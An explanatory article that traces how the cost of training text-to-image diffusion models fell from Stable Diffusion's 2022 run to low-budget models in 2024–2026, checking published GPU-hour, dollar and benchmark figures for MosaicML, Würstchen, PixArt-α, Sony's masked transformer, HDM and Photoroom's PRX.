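# The falling cost of training text-to-image diffusion models, 2022 to 2026

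## What Stable Diffusion cost in 2022, and how training costs are counted

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. The Munich research group CompVis and the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It became one of the best-known models of this kind, partly because anyone could download it and run it on a home graphics card. Training it took about 150,000 hours of computing time on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), added up across all the processors, which was worth several hundred thousand dollars at rental prices. By November 2026, one gaming card could train a much smaller model for about $53, and that model scored higher than Stable Diffusion on a standard test of prompt-following.

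Those two figures cover slightly different things, as do most of the figures researchers published in between. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how training works and how its cost is calculated.

### How a diffusion model learns

The raw material is a large set of images with captions. For each image, the training program adds a random amount of noise and gives the network the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. The network then guesses the clean image. (Some models, Stable Diffusion 1 among them, guess the noise instead. Subtracting the noise from the noisy image gives the clean one, so the task is much the same.) The program measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller. Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, a Sony AI paper on low-cost training, write the average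 error as

L = E ‖F(x + ε; σ, c) − x‖²

Here x is the clean image, c the caption, ε the noise, σ its strength, F the network, and E an average over many images and many draws of noise. The caption matters most when the noise is heavy. When almost nothing of the image is visible, a network that uses the words "red bus" will predict better than one that ignores them, so training pushes the network towards using them. To make a new picture, the user's computer starts from pure noise and a prompt and applies the network repeatedly, typically 50 times for Stable Diffusion.

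Stable Diffusion does all this on latents, which are compressed versions of images, instead of on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, makes the latents and turns finished ones back into pictures. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, latents are eight times smaller along each side than the image and have four numbers per position in place of three colour values. A 512×512 image thus shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Another ready-made network, the text encoder, converts the caption into numbers that the image model can use. Stable Diffusion 1 took its text encoder from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text.

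The text encoder and autoencoder stay fixed while the denoising network is trained, and headline costs usually cover only that network. The omitted cost is not always trivial. *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the autoencoder as an off-the-shelf part and excludes it from the training cost, but reports that training the team's own took about 25 hours on 64 GPUs.

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 denoise with a U-Net, a network built largely from convolutions, which slide small filters across the image. Most of the cheaper models that followed use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. With the same eightfold compression and patches two positions wide, a 256×256 image becomes 256 patches and a 512×512 image becomes 1,024.

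### From arithmetic to dollars

According to Sehwag and colleagues, the compute needed to train a diffusion transformer is proportional to M × N × S, where M is the number of images processed, N the number of parameters and S the number of patches per image. The rule assumes that the network's linear layers do most of the arithmetic. M counts repeated uses of the same image, so a small dataset does not by itself make training cheap. Doubling the width and height of the images quadruples S and therefore the compute, which is one reason developers train at low resolution first.

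The total comes out in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and does not depend on the chip or its price. Turning it into money takes two more numbers, the hourly price of a chip and its utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that the training program achieves:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation) × price per hour

An A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip when Stable Diffusion appeared, has a peak speed of about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 30% utilisation, it takes roughly 300 hours to perform 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $600 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses the same kind of conversion to estimate what OpenAI spends on its models, and puts the general price of the newer H100 at around $2 an hour. Every saving since 2022 has come from reducing the number of images, parameters or patches, the chips'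 idle time, or the hourly price.

Most papers report training compute in GPU-hours, which depend on both the amount of arithmetic and how fully the chip is used, and which mean little unless the chip is named. Sehwag and colleagues found an H100 2.5 times as fast as an A100 in their training. Chen and colleagues put the A100 at 2.2 times the speed of the older V100 for a U-Net and 5 times for a transformer, so converting GPU-hours between chips also depends on the network.

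### The 2022 baselines

CompVis lists 150,000 A100-hours for Stable Diffusion 1, on 256 chips, or about 24 days of continuous running. The figure appears in an estimate of carbon emissions, is evidently rounded, and covers several saved versions of the model. *Würstchen* (2023) assigns it to version 1.4, while Chen and colleagues assign it to version 1.5 and express it as 6,250 GPU-days.

The number of images is less certain than the number of hours. From the training steps that CompVis lists, version 1.4 processed about 2.4 billion images, counting repeats. For version 1.5, Chen and colleagues give 2 billion and Sehwag and colleagues give 4.8 billion. Some of these counts may include repeats while others do not. The discrepancy matters when explaining where a saving came from, because the image count, M, is one of the three factors in the cost rule.

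The baseline for version 2 is 200,000 A100-hours, from Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. Later papers usually quote that number for version 2.1, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* repeats it. But version 2.1 went through 220,000 training steps on top of the 1.4 million behind the 2.0 base model, so the figure carried over from 2.0 is probably a little low for 2.1.

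Dollar figures vary much more. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, put the market price of the original 150,000 hours at about $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023) also cites Mostaque in *Import AI 328*, but gives around $300,000. Chen and colleagues estimate $320,000 from September 2023 cloud prices. Sehwag and colleagues price a machine with eight A100s at $12 an hour, and at that rate the same run would cost $225,000.

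| Source of the price | Dollars per A100-hour | Cost of 150,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mostaque, in The Decoder | 4.00 | $600,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2.13 | $320,000 |
| Mostaque, in Clark | 2.00 | $300,000 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 1.50 | $225,000 |

The work is the same in every row, so a run priced at $1.50 an hour looks 2.7 times cheaper than Mostaque's $600,000 run even if it takes just as many hours. Comparing A100-hours avoids that problem, but any errors in the hours remain. The figure usually given for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is an example. Chen and colleagues list it as 41,667 A100-days, or one million hours, the same number that Mostaque, a competitor, had offered on Twitter as a probable total.

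All four prices are also final-run costs, which cover the training run that produced the published model but not experiments, data preparation or salaries. Stability AI's wider spending gives some idea of how much they leave out. An article on Stability AI's website describes a cluster of more than 4,000 A100s and cites a Business Insider report that operations and cloud spending had passed $50 million. OSnews quotes a Forbes report on an internal forecast of $99 million for computing in 2023. These sums also cover work on audio, video and 3D models, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of one image model, but spending on that scale pays for much more than final runs.

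### The first cut: the same model, better engineering

The first big cost reduction came without changing the model. In January 2023, MosaicML, a startup that sold software and computing for training (Databricks later bought it), announced that it could train Stable Diffusion from scratch for under $160,000. dblalock (2023), a newsletter sponsored by MosaicML, credits almost all of the saving to system-level work such as faster data loading and better cluster management, and says MosaicML actually quoted this price to customers.

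The newsletter compares the $160,000 with Stability AI's $600,000, which overstates the gain from engineering. The $600,000 is for training version 1 at $4 per GPU-hour, whereas MosaicML charged about $2 and its benchmark follows the training schedule of version 2. In GPU-hours, the fall is from 200,000 to 78,735, a factor of 2.5.

The same benchmark shows that training on a larger cluster finishes sooner but costs more, because each GPU is used less efficiently. MosaicML estimated that training on 256 GPUs would take 13 days and 78,735 A100-hours. The same job on eight GPUs would take 259 days but only 49,696 A100-hours, at $99,000. Each GPU processed about 16 images a second in the small cluster and 10 in the large one, where it spent more of its time exchanging data with the other GPUs and waiting for them.

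A few months later MosaicML trained a model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 for $47,700. Patel, Yuen and colleagues, in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, explain the changes one by one:

- **Memory.** They fixed a fault in their use of a fast attention routine that had been wasting memory. Each GPU could then handle eight images at a time instead of four, and A100s work more efficiently on larger batches.
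- **Latents in advance.** The autoencoder and text encoder never change, yet standard training runs them again each time an image comes round. MosaicML's schedule used every image about seven times, so computing the latents once and storing them avoided six repeats.
- **Lower precision.** They ran the normalisation layers, which keep values inside the network in a stable range, with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. The training error followed an identical curve. With the memory saved here and by storing latents, each GPU could take 16 images at a time.
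- **Shared updates.** Normally every GPU updates a full copy of the model after each step. With 128 GPUs this had become a bottleneck, so they gave each GPU a small part of the update to compute and pass on.
- **Late averaging.** Stable Diffusion 2 keeps a running average of its parameters throughout training. Early values fade to almost nothing in that average, so they computed it only over the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps.

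Together these changes made training 2.71 times as fast on 128 GPUs at the higher resolution. Patel and colleagues projected from measured speed that the optimised run would take 21,000 A100-hours and cost under $42,000. The actual run cost $47,700, which includes evaluation and restarts after hardware failures and is therefore the better guide to what a buyer would pay.

The U-Net, the number of images and the resolution were unchanged, so the eightfold fall from Stability AI's 200,000 hours came almost entirely from using the chips more fully and avoiding repeated computation. According to a copy of MosaicML's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, storing the latents costs $7,600, compared with roughly $31,000 to $34,000 for training the U-Net. Sehwag and colleagues leave this step out of their costs because many later runs can reuse the latents. That is reasonable for a laboratory planning many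 runs, but less so for someone who wants to train one model once.

Others got similar results. *CommonCanvas* (2023), a research paper by Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues that drew on MosaicML's code, reports a speed-up of nearly three times. It also reports that about 70 million captioned images, roughly 3% of the data used for Stable Diffusion 2, were enough to match that model's quality. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient Stable Diffusion Pre-Training with Ray* (Xiao and Chen, 2024), written for the software company Anyscale, reports training Stable Diffusion 2 on about 2 billion images for under $40,000. Anyscale and MosaicML were both advertising a product, but the price is credible because the two firms reported similar figures using different software.

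### What the quality scores measure

A low training cost matters only if the cheaper model is about as good as the expensive one, and most papers report two scores as evidence that it is.

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Researchers usually take 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and generate an image for each. They then run the real and generated pictures through an image classifier called Inception-v3, which reduces each picture to a list of numbers. FID is the distance between the two sets of lists:

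FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ terms are the averages of each set, the Σ terms describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical statistics give zero, so lower is better. The formula does not measure whether a picture matches its caption or looks good. Chen and colleagues point out that the classifier was also trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that overlaps little with the range of pictures people now ask for. They cite evidence that on COCO a better FID tends to go with less attractive images. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chen and colleagues list 9.62, while Sehwag and colleagues measured 11.18.

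Researchers have a motive to criticize a metric on which their model scores badly. Würstchen has an FID of 23.60 in the comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, and its paper argues for the model's quality partly from a study of user preferences. The PixArt-α paper advises against relying on FID, and its warning is harder to dismiss because the model scored 7.32, well ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

GenEval tests whether a model draws what the prompt asks for, which FID does not measure. The prompts are short descriptions of objects, and software checks the pictures against them. The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the average of six categories, which can differ widely. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.43 overall. It draws a single requested object 97% of the time and gets the colour right 76% of the time, but it draws two requested objects together only 38% of the time and positions them correctly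 only 4% of the time. Version 2.1 scores 0.50 overall but only 7% on position. GenEval does not measure realism, style or legible lettering, so a model's score can rise without its pictures looking any better.

FID and GenEval barely distinguished two models that Sehwag and colleagues trained, one on real images only and the other on a mix of real and AI-generated images. The real-only model had an FID of 12.72 and the mixed-data model 12.66, and both scored 0.46 on GenEval. But when both models were given the same set of prompts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can judge images, preferred the mixed-data model in 63% of comparisons and the real-only model in 21%. On a second set, the split was 40% to 21%. GPT-4o was standing in for human raters, who might have split differently, but gaps this wide suggest that FID and GenEval missed a difference between the models.

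## 2023: Würstchen and PixArt-α train with far fewer GPU-hours

Two research projects in 2023 changed the model and its training, whereas MosaicML had kept Stable Diffusion's design and made better use of the chips. Würstchen, from researchers in Germany and Canada, compresses images much more than Stable Diffusion does before the main network learns from them. PixArt-α, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and several universities, splits the training into stages and uses far more detailed captions. Both teams reported training with about an eighth of the GPU time used for a Stable Diffusion model.

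### Würstchen's smaller latent

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses images 8:1 along each side, so a 1024×1024 image becomes a 128×128 latent with 16,384 positions. The main network in Würstchen works on a 24×24 latent with 576 positions, about 28 times fewer. Pernías and colleagues call this 42:1 compression because each side shrinks from 1,024 to 24.

An ordinary autoencoder can't rebuild a sharp picture from such a heavily compressed image, so Würstchen uses a second diffusion model to fill in the missing detail. The system has three parts, Stages A, B and C, which were trained in that order.

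Stage A is a small autoencoder with 18 million parameters. It compresses each side of the image only 4:1, so a 1024×1024 image becomes a 256×256 latent that still holds most of the detail.

Stage B is a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters. During training, another network, the Semantic Compressor, reduces each image to a 24×24 grid with 16 numbers per position, and Stage B learns to rebuild the image's Stage A latent from that grid and the caption. The compressor starts as an image classifier trained on ImageNet and continues to train alongside Stage B. The team sometimes adds noise to the grid so that Stage B learns to handle imperfect ones.

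Stage C, also a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, learns to produce these grids from captions alone. To generate an image, Stage C turns the prompt into a grid in 60 steps, Stage B expands the grid into a detailed latent in 12 steps, and Stage A decodes the latent into pixels.

Stage C determines almost everything a viewer would recognise in the picture. The Würstchen paper checked this by training a tiny decoder to turn the grids straight into images. The results closely resembled the finished pictures but were blurrier, while Stage B without a grid produced mostly textures. Würstchen takes less compute to train because Stage C, which learns how text corresponds to image content, works on the smallest latents.

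The saving in GPU-hours is still well short of 28 times. Most of Stable Diffusion 2's training was at 512 pixels or below, and a 512-pixel image has 4,096 positions in an 8:1 latent, only about seven times the 576 in Würstchen's grid. Much of a U-Net's computation is also on downsampled copies of the latent, whereas Stage C keeps all 576 positions throughout.

Würstchen's training schedule implies that Stage C also processed fewer images than Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 1.35 billion versus roughly 2.4 billion, counting repeats. Stage C processed more than half of its images as 12×12 grids, which have only 144 positions each. The images came from a dataset of 103 million that the team filtered from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web.

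### What Würstchen cost and how good it was

Würstchen took about 35,600 A100-hours to train, with 24,602 for Stage C and another 11,000 for Stage B. Stable Diffusion 2.1 took 200,000, about 5.6 times as many. Pernías and colleagues compare the 200,000 hours with Stage C alone, which raises the ratio to about eight.

The higher total, which includes Stage B, is the fairer measure of the compute needed to build Würstchen from scratch. Stage B is as large as Stage C and took almost half as long to train, and nobody had one to reuse until this team made it. There is a case for leaving it out, because other developers can now reuse it as they reuse Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

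To test whether the compression helped, the Würstchen team also trained a conventional latent diffusion model for about 25,000 GPU-hours. It used a 1-billion-parameter U-Net with Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder and text encoder. Its FID was 43.5, against 23.6 for Würstchen (lower is better).

This large gap probably overstates the benefit. The conventional model trained for as many hours as Stage C alone, so the comparison leaves out the 11,000 hours spent on Stage B. More importantly, MosaicML projected that a model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 would take 21,000 A100-hours, which implies that a U-Net trained for 25,000 hours can do much better than the conventional model did.

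Würstchen's FID is also much worse than Stable Diffusion's, which is around 10 for version 1.5. The team argues that FID reacts to changes people hardly notice. When they saved real COCO photographs as JPEGs at 70% quality, the FID between the originals and the copies was 10.5. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in FID, but it doesn't fully explain Würstchen's score, since even JPEGs at 50% quality reached only 15.1.

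Pernías and colleagues prefer PickScore, a model trained to predict which of two images a person would choose. Würstchen scored higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1 in most comparisons, but SDXL, Stability AI's larger 2023 model, scored higher than Würstchen.

Ninety unpaid volunteers also made about 4,000 choices between images from Würstchen and Stable Diffusion 2.1, without knowing which model had made which image. On a varied set of test prompts, Würstchen matched or beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 in most categories. It did worse on indoor scenes, on plants and produce, and on prompts for symbols or a particular number of objects. The team suspects that a 24×24 grid is too coarse to arrange objects precisely, and Stage B can't fix layout mistakes. In the first of the two rounds, a few volunteers cast a large share of the votes, so their tastes may have strongly affected the results.

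A larger version, released as Stable Cascade, took about 64,000 GPU-hours for Stages B and C together, nearly twice as many as the original. In a study with 50 participants, people preferred its images to SDXL's, so the design kept improving with size.

### How PixArt-α divides the training

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training is slow because the network has to learn three things at once: what natural images look like, how words correspond to pictures, and which images people find attractive. They trained PixArt-α on these one after another, with different data for each. Multiplying the steps by the batch sizes in their appendix gives the number of images the model processed at each stage.

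| What the model learns | Image size | Different images | Images processed, with repeats | V100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 256 | 1 million | 0.31 billion | 88 |
| Text and images | 256 | 10 million | 1.71 billion | 672 |
| Attractive images | 256 | 14 million | 1.03 billion | 416 |
| Attractive images | 512 | the same 14 million | 0.26 billion | 320 |
| Attractive images | 1024 | the same 14 million | 0.006 billion | 160 |
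| Total | | 25 million | 3.3 billion | 1,656 |

Chen and colleagues stress that PixArt-α's 25 million training images are only 1.25% of the 2 billion they list for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The smaller dataset meant less data to collect but not less computation, because PixArt-α processed about 3.3 billion images counting repeats, more than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. In the text stage, it went through each of the 10 million images about 170 times.

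Training mostly at low resolution saved much more. The model trained on about 92% of the images at 256 pixels, while the remaining 8%, at higher resolution, took 29% of the GPU time.

PixArt-α started training with parameters from DiT rather than random ones. DiT is a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds, and has no text input. To add text, PixArt-α inserts a cross-attention layer into each of DiT's 28 blocks, which lets every image patch use information from the words of the prompt. These layers initially output zero, so they don't disrupt what DiT has already learned.

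The team also removed a part that a text model doesn't need. In DiT, every block has a small network that works out how strongly to scale and shift the values passing through its normalisation layers:

Sᵢ = fᵢ(c + t)

Here Sᵢ is the set of scales and shifts for block i, c the image category and t the noise level. These small networks hold 27% of DiT's parameters. PixArt-α has no categories, so it uses one shared network and gives each block a short list of learned corrections, Eᵢ:

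Sᵢ = f(t) + Eᵢ

Chen and colleagues call this adaLN-single. They set the initial corrections so that, at one chosen noise level, each block receives the same values as in DiT without a category. The change cut the model from 833 million parameters to 611 million and memory use from 29 GB to 23 GB. It reduced computation only slightly, because the small networks had run once per image rather than once per patch. FID was somewhat better with the original layers, but the team judged the pictures equally good.

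The borrowed parameters mattered more. When the team trained a version without them, it drew distorted objects even after 200,000 extra steps.

Captions on the web often describe little of what a picture shows. Those in the LAION dataset average 6.4 nouns per image. Chen and colleagues raised the average to 20.9 by having LLaVA, an open model that can describe images, write new, detailed captions. They then switched to images from SAM, a dataset made for teaching computers to outline objects. Its photographs contain many objects, whereas LAION has a lot of simple product shots from shopping sites. LLaVA's captions for SAM averaged 29.3 nouns, so PixArt-α could learn more connections between words and objects from each image.

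The new captions were denser but covered a narrower vocabulary. LAION's original captions include about 210,000 different nouns that appear more than ten times, compared with only 23,000 in the SAM captions. The last stage widened the range with 4 million images from JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made by the commercial generator Midjourney, and 10 million from an internal dataset. Because that dataset was internal, outsiders could not repeat the whole training process with the same data.

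### How good PixArt-α was

PixArt-α's FID of 7.32 is less informative than its results on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a model gives objects the right colours, shapes, textures and relationships. PixArt-α came first in five of six categories, scoring 0.669 for colour against 0.377 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.588 for SDXL.

PixArt-α had a much smaller lead over the best U-Net, GORS, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2 that scored 0.660 for colour. This suggests that suitable further training could give a U-Net a good part of PixArt-α's advantage over the older models.

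In a user study, 50 people ranked pictures that PixArt-α and four other models generated from 300 prompts. Chen and colleagues report a 7.2% improvement over Stable Diffusion 2 in image quality and a 42.4% improvement in how well the pictures matched the prompts. The larger gain in prompt matching is consistent with the detailed captions being the main cause of the improvement. The model still made errors in hands, lettering and the number of objects.

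### Checking the 10.8% figure

PixArt-α is best known for training in 10.8% of the time Stable Diffusion 1.5 took. The figure comes from the abstract of Chen and colleagues' preprint, which gives 675 A100-days and $26,000 for PixArt-α, against 6,250 A100-days and $320,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The final paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, raises PixArt-α's figures to 753 A100-days, or 12%, and $28,400. The old figures are still in the abstract on the conference's website, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, repeats them in its software documentation.

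PixArt-α was trained on 64 V100s, an older chip than the A100, for about 26 days, or 1,656 V100-days. The figures of 675 and 753 A100-days are conversions. The 753 figure is based on an A100 being 2.2 times as fast as a V100, which is the ratio for U-Nets. The ratio for transformers, which appears only in a footnote, is 5 and would give 332 A100-days.

| Basis | A100-days | Share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Team's price | Price at $2.13 an hour |
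|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstract | 675 | 10.8% | $26,000 | $34,600 |
| Final paper, A100 2.2 times as fast | 753 | 12.0% | $28,400 | $38,600 |
| Footnote, A100 5 times as fast | 332 | 5.3% | none given | $17,000 |

The lowest figure may not be right for PixArt-α, even though the model is a transformer. That figure depends on a fivefold speed-up, and the source cited for it is an Nvidia article about a faster way of doing 32-bit arithmetic. PixArt-α almost certainly trained with 16-bit numbers.

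A rough calculation suggests that 12% is a reasonable estimate and that the widely quoted 10.8% is not far off. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Lal and colleagues, 2024) reports that one pass through PixArt-α takes 0.14 trillion multiply-and-add operations for a 256-pixel image, 0.54 trillion at 512 pixels and 2.14 trillion at 1024. Each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, and training on an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as a single pass. For 3.3 billion images, the total is roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 24 trillion operations a second on each V100. A V100 can manage only about 16 trillion with ordinary 32-bit numbers but up to 125 trillion with 16-bit ones, so the training probably used 16-bit arithmetic. At that precision, the A100's peak speed is 2.5 times the V100's, which supports a conversion factor much closer to 2.2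 than to 5.

The dollar comparison is less fair because Chen and colleagues' figures work out to $2.13 per A100-hour for Stable Diffusion but $1.57 for PixArt-α. They may have calculated PixArt-α's cost from the V100-hours they used, at about 71 cents each. At $2.13 per A100-hour, PixArt-α would have cost about $38,600.

The total also omits some work. Generating the SAM captions took 64 V100s about 24 hours, which would add 4%. The team also computed the latents and the text encoder's output in advance and did not count the time. The compute behind the initial ImageNet training is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues list 300,000 steps and 88 V100-days for it, while Li and colleagues say the original DiT parameters came from 7 million steps. If PixArt-α used those parameters, DiT's developers had already done much of the training needed to learn natural images.

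The choice of baseline matters more than any of these omissions. The final paper's 753 A100-days equal about 18,000 A100-hours. That is far less than Stability AI used for its own training, but not far below the 21,000 MosaicML used for a well-engineered U-Net the same year, although PixArt-α could also produce 1024-pixel images.

### Was the transformer cheaper?

In December 2024, Li and colleagues at Amazon tested the PixArt-α design separately from the rest of the recipe. They trained several diffusion transformers and U-Nets with the same autoencoder, text encoder and 250 million captioned images. None of the transformers started from ImageNet parameters. The main measure was TIFA, in which another AI model answers questions about whether each generated picture shows what the prompt asked for.

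After 250,000 steps, the U-Net from Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.80 and a PixArt-style transformer of the same size scored 0.78. A 3-billion-parameter version of the transformer still scored lower than the U-Net after the same number of steps. Li and colleagues conclude that PixArt-style models need more training and more compute than a U-Net to reach similar quality. The original PixArt-α has a third fewer parameters than Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net but needs about one and a half times as much arithmetic for a 256-pixel image.

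The 12% figure is still accurate for that run, but this result weakens the idea that the run needed little compute because the model was a transformer. The Amazon experiment removed the ImageNet start and the dense captions, and the advantage disappeared. Other results from the same study suggest that the captions were one cause. A different transformer, U-ViT, followed prompts better when half of its training captions were long descriptions written by LLaVA.

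U-ViT also weakens the general case against transformers. It processes words and image patches together in one sequence, and a 2.3-billion-parameter version matched SDXL's U-Net after 500,000 steps. It needed nearly four times as much arithmetic per pass as SDXL at 256 pixels, yet generated an image in a quarter of the time on an H100. Transformers mostly perform large matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle efficiently, so a model that needs more FLOP can still need fewer GPU-hours.

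## 2024 to 2026: from $1,890 on eight GPUs to $53 on one

PixArt-α cost about $28,400 to train in 2023. A year later, Sehwag and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890, on one machine with eight H100s. Part of the saving came from deferred masking, which lets the main network skip most of each image during training.

### How deferred masking works

Training costs more when an image is split into more patches, so one way to save compute is masking, which means deleting most of the patches at random and training on the rest. But each patch contains information about only its own small square. If the program deletes 75% of the 256 patches in a 256-pixel image, the network learns from the remaining 64 and gets no information about the rest of the picture.

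Sehwag and colleagues put a small transformer, the patch-mixer, in front of the main network. In the $1,890 model it has six layers and about 13% as many parameters as the main network. A training step on a 256-pixel image then goes as follows:

1. The patch-mixer processes all 256 noisy patches and spreads information among them. A patch showing part of a wheel, for example, can pick up information about the rest of the bus.
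2. The program drops 192 patches at random.
3. The main network processes the other 64 and predicts the clean image at those positions.
4. The program measures the error on those 64 patches and adjusts both networks.

The finished model uses every patch when it generates a picture, so the team ended training at each resolution with a shorter stage without masking.

Based on the team's figures, dropping three-quarters of the patches cuts the compute per 256-pixel image by a factor of 2.6, from about 0.74 trillion FLOP to 0.29 trillion. The reduction is less than fourfold partly because the patch-mixer still processes every patch.

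### Tests against simpler methods

The team tested masking by training a small transformer on 1.3 million captioned pictures from ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The preprint's text reports an FID of 16.5 for plain 75% masking, 5.03 for deferred masking and 3.79 for no masking.

The 5.03 is mislabelled. The preprint's table lists it as a Clip-FID, which uses CLIP instead of the usual image classifier and gives lower numbers. The ordinary FID for the same run is 8.82. In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Sehwag and colleagues again list 5.03 as a Clip-FID, next to an FID of 8.73. Deferred masking still roughly halved the FID, compared with 15.9 and 19.6 in runs with plain masking.

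Larger patches also shorten the sequence. Patches twice as wide leave the same 64 per image, but the model trained with them reached an FID of 9.38, worse than the 7.09 that deferred masking reached after some tuning.

A smaller network is a more serious competitor, since it saves compute without hiding anything. The team compared the two approaches at equal compute and training time:

| Patches dropped | FID, deferred masking | FID, smaller network | Clip-FID, deferred masking | Clip-FID, smaller network |
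|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.74 | 6.60 | 3.45 | 3.85 |
| 75% | 6.96 | 7.09 | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| 87.5% | 8.35 | 7.52 | 5.26 | 5.03 |

Masking did slightly better on both measures at 75%, but worse on both at 87.5%, where only 32 patches remain. The case for masking may be stronger in a general-purpose model, because Sehwag and colleagues expect a wide range of subjects to require many parameters. This test covered only ten kinds of things, too few to tell whether that is true.

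### What $1,890 paid for

The full run had four stages. Multiplying the steps by the batch size of 2,048 gives the number of images processed.

| Image size | Patches dropped | Images processed, with repeats | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 75% | 512 million | 1.47 × 10²⁰ | $800 |
| 256 | none | 61 million | 0.45 × 10²⁰ | $271 |
| 512 | 75% | 102 million | 1.18 × 10²⁰ | $630 |
| 512 | none | 10 million | 0.35 × 10²⁰ | $189 |
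| Total | | 686 million | 3.45 × 10²⁰ | $1,890 |

Training took 2.6 days, or about 505 H100-hours. The team priced each hour at $3.75, 2.5 times its A100 price, to reflect the H100's higher speed. At $2 an hour, the same run would cost about $1,000.

Masking cut the compute for Sony's run by a factor of 2.3, from about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. PixArt-α took about ten times as many FLOP as the masked run and processed nearly five times as many images, so masking was not the main reason Sony's run needed so little compute.

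The team also added parameters that add little computation. Every other layer of the main network contains eight small networks called experts, and each expert processes only the patches it scores as most relevant. This improved the FID from 13.7 to 12.7.

The cheap model also owed some of its quality to synthetic images from expensive models that others had already trained. Its training set combined 22 million real images with 15 million synthetic ones, 4.2 million from Midjourney and the rest mostly from Stable Diffusion. This is the mixed-data model whose pictures GPT-4o clearly preferred to those of a model trained only on real images. For the conference version, Sehwag and colleagues trained another model with the same compute on 490 million images, all synthetic. It scored 0.52 on GenEval, against 0.46 for the mixed-data model.

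### The claims of 118 and 14 times

Sony's model scores 0.46 on GenEval, between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and its FID of 12.66 is slightly worse than both. It positions two objects correctly only 9% of the time and fails to render even simple words, although the training data included 28,000 pictures containing text.

The text encoder may have contributed to the spelling problem. The team used a version of CLIP because T5, a language model that works better for lettering, was ten times slower. T5's output for 37 million captions would also have filled 36 terabytes, about six times as much as CLIP's.

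Sehwag and colleagues describe the model as 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion and 14 times cheaper than PixArt-α, the best previous low-cost method. Both ratios compare how long each training run would take on a machine with eight A100s: 781 days for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 94 for PixArt-α and 6.6 for Sony's model.

The ratio of 14 is correct, but it compares models of unequal quality. PixArt-α has a much better FID (7.32) and a slightly higher GenEval score (0.48), and it can generate 1024-pixel images, while Sony's model stops at 512. Leaving out PixArt-α's 1024-pixel training stage lowers the ratio only to 13, so the difference in quality is a larger problem than the difference in resolution. The comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is fairer.

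### Sending patches around the middle layers

Later low-cost projects aimed to reduce computation without discarding patches. One method, TREAD, picks a random share of the patches at each training step and skips them past most of the network's layers. They rejoin the others near the end, so the model still makes a prediction for every patch. TREAD needs no extra network such as a patch-mixer.

Yeh (2025), in *Home-made Diffusion Model from Scratch to Hatch*, used TREAD to train HDM, a 343-million-parameter model, on four RTX 5090 gaming cards. Half of the patches took the shortcut until the last stage, when the model trained on complete 1024-pixel images. Renting the cards for the 385-hour run would have cost $535 to $620. Yeh used self-hosted cards, and puts the price of a complete four-card setup at $8,000 to $10,000.

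Yeh trained HDM on a random square cut from each image and gave the model the square's position within the full picture. This avoided the usual step of sorting images into batches by aspect ratio. The positions let the model generate wide or tall pictures, and users could shift or zoom the view by changing them.

However, HDM is an anime model. It was trained mainly on Danbooru2023, which has 7.6 million anime-style images, and later stages added images that included photographs of figurines and work by artists on the illustration site Pixiv. A narrow subject probably makes training easier, and Sehwag and colleagues saw models learn unusually fast on their ten-category dataset. Yeh calls HDM's quality competitive but reports no benchmark scores, only sample pictures. There is little basis for comparing HDM's $535 with the cost of a general-purpose model.

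### Training directly on pixels

In March 2026, the photo-editing company Photoroom trained a general-purpose model in 24 hours on 32 H200s, a newer data-centre chip. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $1,500. Photoroom's engineers describe the run in Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (2026).

They combined TREAD with REPA, a method that borrows knowledge from a network already trained to recognise what pictures show. As the image model processes a noisy picture, REPA compares its internal description of each patch with the description that the other network produces. The training program then minimises

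total error = denoising error + 0.5 × mismatch between the descriptions

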